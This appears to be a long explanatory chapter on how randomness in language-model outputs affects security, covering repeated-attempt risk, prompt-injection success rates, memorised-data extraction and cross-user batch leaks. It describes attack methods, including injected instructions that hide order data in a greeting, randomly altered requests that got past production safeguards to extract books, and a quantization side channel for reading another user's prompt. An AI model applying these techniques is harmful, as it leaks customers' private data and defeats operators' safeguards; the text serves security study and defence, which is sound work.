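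### The refinement paradox

Developers often begin with a loose specification and narrow it down. An implementation "refines" a specification if the specification allows everything the implementation can do. Developers would like every refinement of a secure specification to be secure, but definitions of security that consider only which behaviours are possible do not guarantee this.

O'Neill and colleagues use a two-line program that reads a secret bit, then outputs either 0 or 1 to Low. The specification leaves the choice open. It is secure if we consider only which outputs are possible, since Low may see either value whatever the secret is. But an implementation that outputs the secret bit also satisfies the specification, because it always produces 0 or 1, and it reveals the secret every time.

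| Secret bit | Allowed by the open choice | Fair coin | Copy of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1, half the time each | always 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1, half the time each | always 1 |

The paradox arises only from choices that the specification leaves open, so it is misleading to say, as people sometimes do, that the specification picks the bit "at random". In *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, McIver and Morgan point out that only a fair coin refines a fair coin. If the specification demands equal probabilities whatever the secret is, an implementation that copies the secret violates it. McIver and Morgan also measure how much an open choice could reveal in the worst case, which is the whole bit for a one-bit secret and a one-bit output. They deny that this is really a paradox, because refinement does not preserve every desirable property. For example,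 a correct refinement can be slower than its specification.

Tests can miss this kind of leak. If half of all secret bits are 1, a tally of the copied bits looks just like a tally of coin tosses. A tester would notice the leak only by comparing the outputs with the secrets.

Most specifications for a language model's replies leave many choices open. The shop's style guide might allow the assistant to begin with either "Hello" or "Hi". An attacker who can inject instructions could tell the assistant to use "Hi" if the last order cost more than £100 and "Hello" otherwise, so that the greeting reveals information about the order. Every reply would follow the style guide, and a filter that looks for prices or addresses would find nothing. The more variation the shop accepts as harmless, the more information an attacker can hide in the replies.

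O'Neill and colleagues respond by requiring that a program not leak secrets however someone resolves its open choices. They treat these choices as lists of 0s and 1s drawn up before the program starts, with separate lists for High and Low. Suppose instead that both share a list that begins 1, 0. If the secret is 0, the program uses up the 1 on a choice for High, and Low's output takes the next value, 0. If the secret is 1, the program skips High's choice and Low's output is 1. Low's output therefore reveals the secret, although both choices looked harmless. This suggests avoiding drawing random numbers for different customers from one shared sequence. The method does not cover choices that depend on conditions during the run, and a server's load seems to be such a condition.

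### Roscoe's case for determinism

Using CSP, a mathematical notation for communicating processes, Roscoe (1995) argued for a simpler rule in *CSP and determinism in security modelling*. He held that the best kind of confidentiality property requires the system to look deterministic to Low once High's behaviour has been abstracted away. Mullins, in *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference*, describes the general approach as turning High's actions into non-deterministic choices. If what Low sees is still fully determined after that, High's actions cannot have affected it.

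The main attraction of this property is that refinement preserves it. When Low's view has only one possible behaviour, an implementation has no choice left to resolve insecurely. Roscoe also gave an efficient algorithm for checking the property automatically. McIver and Morgan quote his complaint that it would take considerable sophistry to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely.

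Roscoe's test concerns only Ben's view, which must be determined by what Ben is allowed to know or influence. The shop cannot pass it simply by making its model repeatable. A program that copies a secret to the screen is repeatable, but it fails the test because the screen changes with the secret. An assistant with repeatable inference would likewise fail if its reply to Ben depended on Ana's records.

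The rule also excludes harmless randomness. A fair coin toss shown to Low reveals nothing about High, but it makes Low's view non-deterministic. Roscoe and Huang (2013), in *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, later found the definition unworkable in a version of CSP that includes time, where many processes cannot be refined into deterministic ones. For language models, the probabilistic definition is probably the better ideal, since it tolerates variation in wording. Roscoe's rule seems more useful for the parts of the shop's system that decide who can see an order or receive a refund, where nobody benefits from variation.

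### Was computing ever deterministic?

One objection is that computers have always been unpredictable and security has coped. Programs that run at the same time can race, so the result depends on which finishes first. Networks can deliver messages out of order. Cryptography depends on random keys, and many operating systems load programs at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is.

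Security does not need every part of a system to repeat, and sometimes repetition is a weakness. Good encryption generally mixes a fresh, often random, value into each message so that an eavesdropper cannot tell when someone has sent the same message twice. The correct key still recovers the same text every time. Similarly, a correct program does the same work wherever the operating system randomly places it in memory. In both cases, chance changes something an attacker would like to predict without changing the result for legitimate users. Attackers also have little influence over the odds, since rewording a request does not make a random key easier to guess.

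Race conditions and networks are closer to the problem because their variation is unwanted. If two refund requests for the same order both check the record before either one updates it, the shop may pay twice. Programmers prevent this with a lock that makes the second request wait. Software can use sequence numbers to reorder messages that arrive out of order. *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* presents a programming language whose rules require what an observer sees to be deterministic. This prevents attacks that exploit the timing of operations inside a program or knowledge of how the system schedules them.

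According to the AI Alliance's guide, ordinary non-determinism is usually peripheral to a program's purpose, so testers can replace it with something fixed, such as a fake generator that always returns the same identification number. They could also replace the shop's model with a fake that always returns the same reply, but then they would no longer be testing the part that decides about refunds. The guide cites Adrian Cockcroft's account of similar difficulties at Netflix around 2008, where the content changed constantly and every user saw different recommendations. An unexpected film recommendation, however, rarely breaks a security rule.

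In the support assistant, randomness affects how the system interprets the returns policy. A programmer can use a lock to keep two requests in the right order because the programmer knows that order, but no similar mechanism can correct the reading of an email, because the system relies on the model to decide what the email means. The probabilities also depend on the email, so an attacker can keep rewording it to make a refund more likely.

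The closest precedent for an AI assistant may be an employee. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, Dean Sysman of the security company Axonius said that the profession has always viewed computers as deterministic and people as probabilistic, and that AI is both (ITPro, *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic*, 2026). A human clerk also interprets the returns policy, and may refuse a refund on Monday and grant it on Tuesday. Rather than rely on a single test of the clerk, businesses limit how much one person can refund and require a second signature for larger sums. The comparison is imperfect because a clerk who receives the same strange email forty times in an afternoon will probably mention it to somebody, while the assistant may treat each one as new unless the shop has built a way to detect the repetition.

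## How small failure rates grow over repeated attempts

If the assistant treats every copy of an email as new, an attacker whose hidden instruction didn't work the first time can send it again. The per-attempt failure probability, p, is the chance that one run on a given input breaks a stated security rule, for example by issuing a forbidden refund. A p of 0.001 is small for a single email, but the chance of at least one failure among all the emails the shop receives can be far larger.

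### From one attempt to a thousand

It is easiest to start with the case in which nothing goes wrong. One attempt passes safely with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, all n attempts pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt fails with probability p = 0.001, the chance that all n = 1,000 attempts succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36.8%, which leaves a 63.2% chance of at least one failure. The average number of failures is np = 1, but some batches of a thousand contain two or three failures and others contain none. The chance of at least one failure exceeds 50% at 693 attempts and 95% at about 3,000.

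When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product np. If the shop reduces p to a tenth of its previous value, an attacker needs about ten times as many emails for the same chance of a payout. This is an improvement, but it may make little difference to an attacker who has automated the sending.

The formula also applies without an attacker. If the assistant answers 1,000 ordinary emails a day and has a 0.001 chance of issuing a forbidden refund on each, it will issue at least one on about 63% of days.

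### One success or an unbroken run

Researchers use the name pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. An attacker needs only one success, while a dependable service has to succeed every time. If an attack works 1% of the time, its pass@100 is 63.4%. The assistant withstands that attack 99% of the time, so its pass^100 is 36.6%. The two figures add up to 100% because either the attacker succeeds at least once or the assistant withstands every attempt. At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal, so a test with one attempt per prompt cannot show how much they will differ as k grows.

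Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an estimator of pass@k from research on models that write code. After n trials with c successes, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least one success. If an attack worked in one of ten trials, half of all groups of five include that trial, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The method cannot go beyond the number of trials, so ten trials give no estimate for twenty attempts.

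The wrong measure can make a system look more secure than it is. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if an automated judge labels it harmful in all k checks. Moving from one check to ten lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The whole drop came from randomness in the judge, since it disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. Their rule is a sensible way to handle a judge whose verdicts vary. But if the shop applied an all-or-nothing rule to the attacks themselves, it would record an attack that won a refund in five of ten runs as a failure, even though it had paid five refunds.

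### What an average hides

So far we have treated p as a single number, but different prompts have different failure probabilities. Imagine two sets of 100 prompts, both with an average failure rate of 1%. In the first set, one prompt always fails and the other 99 never do. In the second, every prompt fails 1% of the time. If a tester tries each prompt once, both sets should produce about one failure. After 100 tries per prompt, still only 1% of the prompts in the first set have failed at least once, compared with about 63% in the second.

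The share of prompts that fail at least once in n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all prompts, where pᵢ is the probability that prompt i fails on a single attempt. Each further attempt on a prompt adds less to this share, because a prompt that has already failed cannot be counted again. Uneven probabilities therefore always give a lower share than equal ones with the same average. Putting the average probability p into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ gives an upper limit, which is sometimes far above the actual share.

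A system with a lower share is not necessarily safer. An attacker who tries each of the 100 prompts once is certain to succeed against the first set but has a 63% chance against the second. The shop's risk depends on whether attackers repeat one email or try many different ones. The first set is easier to repair, because running each prompt once reveals the fault.

### Refusals that flip between runs

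Real models lie between these extremes. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

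Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Changing the temperature caused some of these flips, but even at a fixed temperature, 5% to 12% of requests flipped across the five runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Many flips were only between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

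The wording varied far more than the decisions. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of requests, but its label changed for 9.2%, and the judge caused some of those changes.

Instability also varied by subject. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. An average over all 876 requests would not be accurate for either group.

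For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run disagreed with the majority label from all 20 runs on about 7.5% of requests. Using three runs reduced this to about 5%, and using ten reduced it to about 2%. When the temperature was fixed, a single run disagreed with the majority label from five runs on 1.3% of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

These error rates are useful for comparing models on a benchmark, but the majority label is the wrong standard for security. If a model refuses a request in 17 of 20 attempts and complies in the other three, its majority label is "refuse", and a single test that records a refusal counts as correct. But an attacker would need only about seven tries on average to get the forbidden answer.

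Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. Among the 454 pairs of a request and a model with at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. These pairs make up only about 13% of the 3,504 in the experiment, so the figure does not mean that two tries usually defeat a model. However, 20 runs would miss a 1% compliance rate about 82% of the time, and an attacker with a thousand tries could easily exploit a rate that low. The requests also contained no wording designed to defeat the models' training, and Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently.

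### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running every prompt a thousand times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict the result from fewer runs. It needs an assumption about how p varies between prompts, and they use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 in which the density at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

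The mean of p is α / (α + β). When α is well below 1 and β is larger, p is close to zero for most prompts and much higher for a few.

Each prompt keeps its own fixed p, and attempts on the same prompt are independent. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the distribution gives the share of prompts that survive N attempts. For large N, this is approximately

Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to fractions, but the part containing it is constant for a given α and β. The surviving share therefore changes with N only through the factor N^(−α). If all prompts had the same p, the share would shrink exponentially. Under the Beta distribution it shrinks much more slowly. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by 10^(−α), which roughly halves it when α = 0.3. A larger α means risk grows faster (one remark in the paper has this reversed).

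The table shows the share of prompts in each of four imaginary sets that would fail at least once. Each set has an average failure rate of 1%.

| How p varies between prompts | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
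| One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

To use SABER, a tester tries each prompt n times, finds the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and extends the success rate observed after n attempts:

predicted success at N = 1 − (1 − observed success at n) × (n / N)^α

If 70% of prompts have failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the method predicts that about 85% will fail within 1,000.

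Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed rate into the repeated-trials formula, was off by 12.04 points on average. This method assumes that p = 0 for any request on which all 100 attempts failed, and so predicts that further attempts will never succeed. In one combination of attack, model and judge, attacks eventually succeeded on 75.2% of requests, compared with predictions of 74.3% from SABER and 63.4% from the simpler method. SABER's worst prediction was about six points too low.

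The method can also predict how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. In three cases, SABER predicted about 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Some attacks' success rates grow faster than others' with repeated attempts, which can change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have prepared for the method that was less successful by the fifteenth.

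Two features of SABER limit what it can show about non-determinism. First, each attempt draws a new attack prompt as well as a new response and a new verdict from the judge, so the growth in risk does not come from the model's variation alone. Second, the Beta distribution gives the attack some chance of succeeding on every request, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as N grows. If an ordinary program blocked some requests outright, the prediction would be too high at large enough N. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted values apply only to the requests and the combination of attack, model and judge that produced them.

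### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Tests on agents are more relevant to the shop than tests of harmful questions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. While working on legitimate tasks in simulated settings, such as an office or a bank, the agent came across data containing malicious instructions. The attacks had five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks' average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

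Some developers now publish similar figures in system cards, the documents that describe the tests they ran on a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports results for up to 200 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for 1 and 15 attempts on a newer benchmark. The last column of the table shows what the repeated-trials formula would give if every attack had the same chance of success.

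| Model | Source | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Reported success | Success if p were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
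| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Every reported figure is below the one calculated by assuming equal probabilities, as expected if the probabilities are uneven. The gap is small after 10 or 15 attempts and large after 100 or more, presumably because the cases most likely to fail do so early, leaving those less likely to fail. For Opus 4.5, using the single-attempt rate to predict the failure rate over 100 attempts would have given a figure 36 percentage points too high, while treating the single-attempt rate as the whole risk would have underestimated it by 58 points.

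The table's results come from different tests, so they do not show how much the models have improved. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the older one's best possible score. Comparisons on the same test are more informative, such as the fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

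Even the ranking of two models can depend on the setting. On the newer benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. But in a browser test without safeguards, Anthropic found attack success rates of 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Results for Opus 4.6 varied even more. In a restricted coding environment, attacks failed in all 200 attempts, but through a graphical interface they succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The shop would need figures for an agent that reads email and issues refunds, and a good result in a coding test is weak evidence that such an agent would be secure.

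Reporting results by number of attempts is still far from standard. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026 and found such results only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that an agent processes. That average could come from a few attacks that nearly always work or from hundreds that each work occasionally.

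### Correlated attempts, bans and changing attacks

The formula assumes independent attempts, but many things can link them. At temperature 0, most repeated requests in Larsen's experiment got the same decision every time, so sending one email a thousand times does not give an attacker a thousand independent attempts. Emails that arrive in the same busy hour share the server's load, and an agent that keeps notes may remember an earlier attempt. If each attempt has the same p, the average number of failures is still np, but this correlation makes the failures cluster. The shop would have more days without forbidden refunds, and more losses on the days when they occurred.

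Attackers may also run out of attempts. Suppose the shop notices each attack with probability d and immediately blocks the sender. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.001 and no detection, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If the shop catches 1% of attempts, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 9%. Even mediocre detection looks very good in this calculation, which assumes that blocked attackers stay away, but they can return with a new email address for almost nothing. A large group of people can also make many attempts. In a public competition that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models.

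An attacker who learns from failures will change the email, which changes p. The chance of at least one success is then 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all attempts, where pᵢ is the chance of success on attempt i. If the attacker raises p from 0.1% to 1% after 500 emails, the chance of a payout within 1,000 emails rises from 63% to 99.6%. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest one succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. In CAISI's other experiment, trying the same attacks 25 times raised the success rate by 23 percentage points. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that improving an attack can raise the success rate more than repeating it.

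## Confidentiality when disclosure is a matter of chance

An attacker may want a customer's home address. For a conventional program, the question is usually whether the address can come out at all, but for a language model it is more useful to ask how likely it is to come out, and in how many queries. When the software samples from the model's full distribution, every text has a nonzero probability, so any secret can come out.

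A disclosure is also harder to undo than a refund, because the shop cannot make a stranger forget an address. It is hard for an attacker to tell the real address from the plausible ones that the model makes up. But Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that attackers can often check sensitive details, such as credit card numbers, by other means. A secret can then be as useful to them if it emerges on the hundredth attempt as on the first.

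### Extraction within n queries

Hayes and colleagues study secrets in a model's training data. A model can memorise parts of this data, and users can sometimes prompt it until it reproduces them. The usual test runs once and gives a yes-or-no result. It prompts the model with the opening of a training passage (often 50 tokens) and checks whether greedy decoding produces the next 50 tokens exactly.

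Their alternative, (n, p)-discoverable extraction, allows for sampling and repeated queries. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent runs from its opening have a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once. Here p is the attacker's overall chance of success, while p_z is the chance that a single run reproduces passage z. By the repeated-trials formula, 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ must be at least p, and solving for n gives

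n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

Suppose a model gives each token of a ten-token address a probability of 50%. The whole address then has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so 693 queries again give an even chance of extracting it. The table also includes one secret that is much easier to extract and one that is much harder.

| Chance per query (p_z) | Queries for a 10% chance | Queries for a 50% chance | Queries for a 95% chance |
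|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 10,536 | 69,315 | 299,572 |

A tester who knows the secret and can read the model's token probabilities can calculate p_z in one pass by multiplying the probabilities of the secret's tokens, instead of sending all these queries. Hayes and colleagues checked this method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities. Many commercial services hide the token probabilities, so testers have to rely on sampling.

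The definition does not set acceptable values for n and p, and Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend none, because extracting a stock phrase matters less than extracting somebody's phone number. If the shop decided that an attacker should have at most a 1% chance of getting an address within 10,000 queries, p_z could be no higher than about one in a million. The shop could also limit how many queries each customer sends, although attackers can open more accounts.

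### What greedy tests miss

Testing with greedy decoding can overstate or understate the chance that sampling will disclose the ten-token address. If every token of the address is the most probable one at its step, greedy decoding produces the address every time, while sampling produces it about once in 1,024 replies. If another token is even slightly more probable at any step, greedy decoding never produces the address, but sampling still can.

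Hayes and colleagues show a real passage whose ending greedy decoding failed to reproduce. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens, but ranked the correct 37th token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. With sampling, each run had a 16.2% chance of producing the full continuation.

Such misses were common in the main experiment, which used 10,000 emails from the Enron dataset and Pythia, a family of open models whose training data included those emails. Sampling drew only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages, but an attacker with unlimited queries could extract 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

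An attacker with few queries would have extracted fewer passages than the greedy test suggested. On the smaller model, it took more than 17 queries per passage for the share of passages with at least an even chance of being extracted to match the greedy rate. When the required chance was 99.9%, it took more than 169. The choice of test can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of queries.

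The number of sampling steps in a diffusion language model also affects p_z. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, in no fixed order. Suppose a model has memorised "12 Elm" and "40 Oak" and finds them equally likely. If it fills both blanks in the same step, it chooses the words independently and writes "12 Elm" a quarter of the time. If it fills one blank first, the second choice can depend on the first, and "12 Elm" appears half the time. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that more steps make exact reproduction more likely, provided that extra correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. An operator who raises the number of steps to improve the writing may therefore also raise the chance of a disclosure. In the paper's tests, diffusion models leaked considerably less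 personal information than conventional language models.

### Memorised text and lucky guesses

With enough queries, a model might produce a training passage without having memorised it. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails the model had not been trained on. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 queries, the model reproduced 4.4% of the training passages and 0.3% of the unseen ones. Chance therefore seems to explain little of the result, though the unseen emails came from a spam collection and may have been harder or easier to predict than Enron's business correspondence.

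*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares more closely matched texts: 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before a model's training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to complete only ten tokens, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore due to ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

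Short secrets, such as phone numbers and door codes, are hard for a security team to assess because a model can produce them by chance. If the assistant is no more likely to write a customer's four-digit code than any other, an attacker who sees it once in 10,000 replies learns no more than they would by guessing. The code has leaked only if it appears more often than it would from a model that never had access to it.

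The same researchers also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they set the threshold for memorisation at the probability of the most predictable passage in a newer Dan Brown novel, which the model could not have seen. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% had a 95% chance of coming out word for word within 100,000 queries. The threshold probability was about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand queries per second, generating a passage with that probability would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

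A text can be in a model and still be safe in practice from someone who can only sample the model's outputs. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) rejects the idea that memorised data exist only when somebody observes them, and notes that some can be extracted every time and others only some of the time. A low probability of extraction (p_z) is much weaker protection once an attacker has the model's weights, because a search method cited by Cooper and colleagues can recover some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

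### Extraction from commercial models

Commercial services add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025. The best runs on the first Harry Potter book recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the services. Most experiments on other books recovered 10% or less.

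Getting past the safeguards of Gemini and Grok took no special effort. For Claude and GPT-4.1, Ahmed and colleagues sent randomly altered requests until one worked, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. A tester who stopped at 5,000 would have recorded that GPT-4.1's safeguard held. The changes in wording probably contributed to the eventual successes, so the counts do not measure the effect of sampling alone.

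These results are weaker evidence about private records than about books, because popular novels appear in many copies and are widely quoted. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data, so an address that occurred once would probably be much harder to extract than a chapter of Harry Potter. The shop's addresses may not be in the training data. They reach the assistant through order lookups, and the same formula applies if p_z is the chance that the assistant gives one customer's address to another. That chance depends heavily on the attacker's wording, so there is no single value for a given model.

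### Leaks between users in one batch

Secrets could also pass between customers whose live requests share a batch, but sharing a batch does not necessarily disclose anything. Rounding differences caused by batch size do not depend on the content of the other messages. If Ana and Ben shared a batch and Ana sent a different message of the same length, Ben would get the same result. At most, he could learn something about how busy the server was.

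The situation is different if the contents of Ana's message affect Ben's output. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier examples. In some mixture-of-experts models, each sub-network selects which tokens to process from the whole batch, so tokens from different users compete for places. Yona and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could steal the prompt of another user in the same batch by exploiting how such a model breaks ties. An earlier paper, also from 2024, showed that an attacker could damage or manipulate the output of another user in the batch by filling the sub-networks' limited space. Küchler and colleagues (2025) showed that someone who controls a model's design could hide a mechanism in it that copies data between requests.

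Timing and packet sizes are a separate cause of leaks. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) inferred the topics of encrypted conversations from these alone.

### Quantamination

Foerster and colleagues found a leak that needs neither a mixture-of-experts model nor a hidden mechanism. They call it Quantamination, from "quantization" and "contamination". Quantization means storing numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. A common version replaces each number with a whole number from 0 to 255, using a scaling factor:

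scale = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

The software divides each value by a scale and rounds the result. Under dynamic quantization, it calculates the scale from the intermediate values it has just computed. Under the per-tensor setting, it uses one scale for all the values in the batch, including those from other people's requests.

Suppose Ben's values run from 0 to 2.55. Alone, they give a scale of 0.01, and a value of 1.27 becomes 127, which stands for exactly 1.27. If Ana's request then joins the batch and one of its values is 7.65, the scale rises to 0.03 and Ben's 1.27 becomes 42, which stands for 1.26. Ana's text causes small changes like this in layer after layer, and they reach the probabilities of Ben's output tokens. If Ben can see those probabilities precisely enough, he has evidence about her text.

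In the test runs that finished within a four-hour limit, the attacker used that evidence to recover 99.6% to 100% of another user's tokens. A model trained on children's stories finished all 100 runs on similar stories but only 8 of 100 on news text, and the two general-purpose models finished 96 and 88 of their runs. The models were tiny, with 1 million to 135 million parameters, the secrets were at most 20 tokens long, and each batch contained only the attacker's and the victim's requests. The experiment shows that the channel can leak almost all of a short text, but it does not show that an attacker could read a stranger's email on a large commercial service.

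Whether a server has this weakness depends on its software and settings. The table follows Foerster and colleagues' description. vLLM, SGLang and DeepSpeed are programs for serving language models, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch are general machine-learning software, and FP8 and INT8 are 8-bit number formats.

| Software and configuration | How it sets the scale | Can leak between users? |
|---|---|---|
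| vLLM, online FP8 mode | One scale per batch, by default | Yes |
| SGLang, per-tensor FP8 | One scale per batch, if the operator selects it | Yes |
| ONNX Runtime, dynamic INT8 | One scale per batch, by default | Yes |
| PyTorch, standard quantization tools | One scale per batch, by default | Yes |
| vLLM, models prepared with its separate compression tool | One scale per token | No |
| SGLang, standard FP8 and INT8 modes | One scale per token | No |
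| DeepSpeed, ZeroQuant | One scale per token | No |

The fix is to compute a separate scale for each token. Ana's large value then affects only the rounding of her own token, which eliminates this channel. Separate scales can also improve quality and speed. A single extreme value no longer makes everyone else's numbers coarser, and on modern GPUs the separate calculations can be faster because the processor cores do not have to coordinate to produce a single result. Scales that the operator fixes in advance also prevent the leak, since no live request affects them.

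To attack a real service, the attacker must share a batch with the victim, know the model and how the server quantizes it, and see output probabilities, which many services hide. Larger batches add noise, although Foerster and colleagues argue that this would not remove the weakness. When they sent one prompt 20 times at temperature 0 to a Llama model on a commercial host, the output probabilities varied between runs. An attacker would have to separate the victim's influence from that variation, so non-determinism helps protect the victim's confidentiality here.

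### Identifying the server from its answers

Rounding can also disclose facts about the server, because each combination of hardware and software tends to add numbers in its own order. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, using greedy decoding on three systems. One system gave "No" a probability of 62%, another gave "Yes" and "No" equal probability, and the third gave "Yes" 56%. One such answer is weak evidence, but a pattern over many near ties can identify a system.

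They built 30 systems from four serving programs, six software components for a central step called attention, and three types of GPU. They then tested whether a classifier could identify each part from the text of the answers alone. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy over three models.

| Part | Random guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.9 |
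|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature 0, as few as 113 prompts were enough. Sampling hid part of the pattern, but the attackers recovered some of it by asking each question up to 50 times. They had to prepare and use the classifier at the same temperature; otherwise, its accuracy fell to between 30% and 49%.

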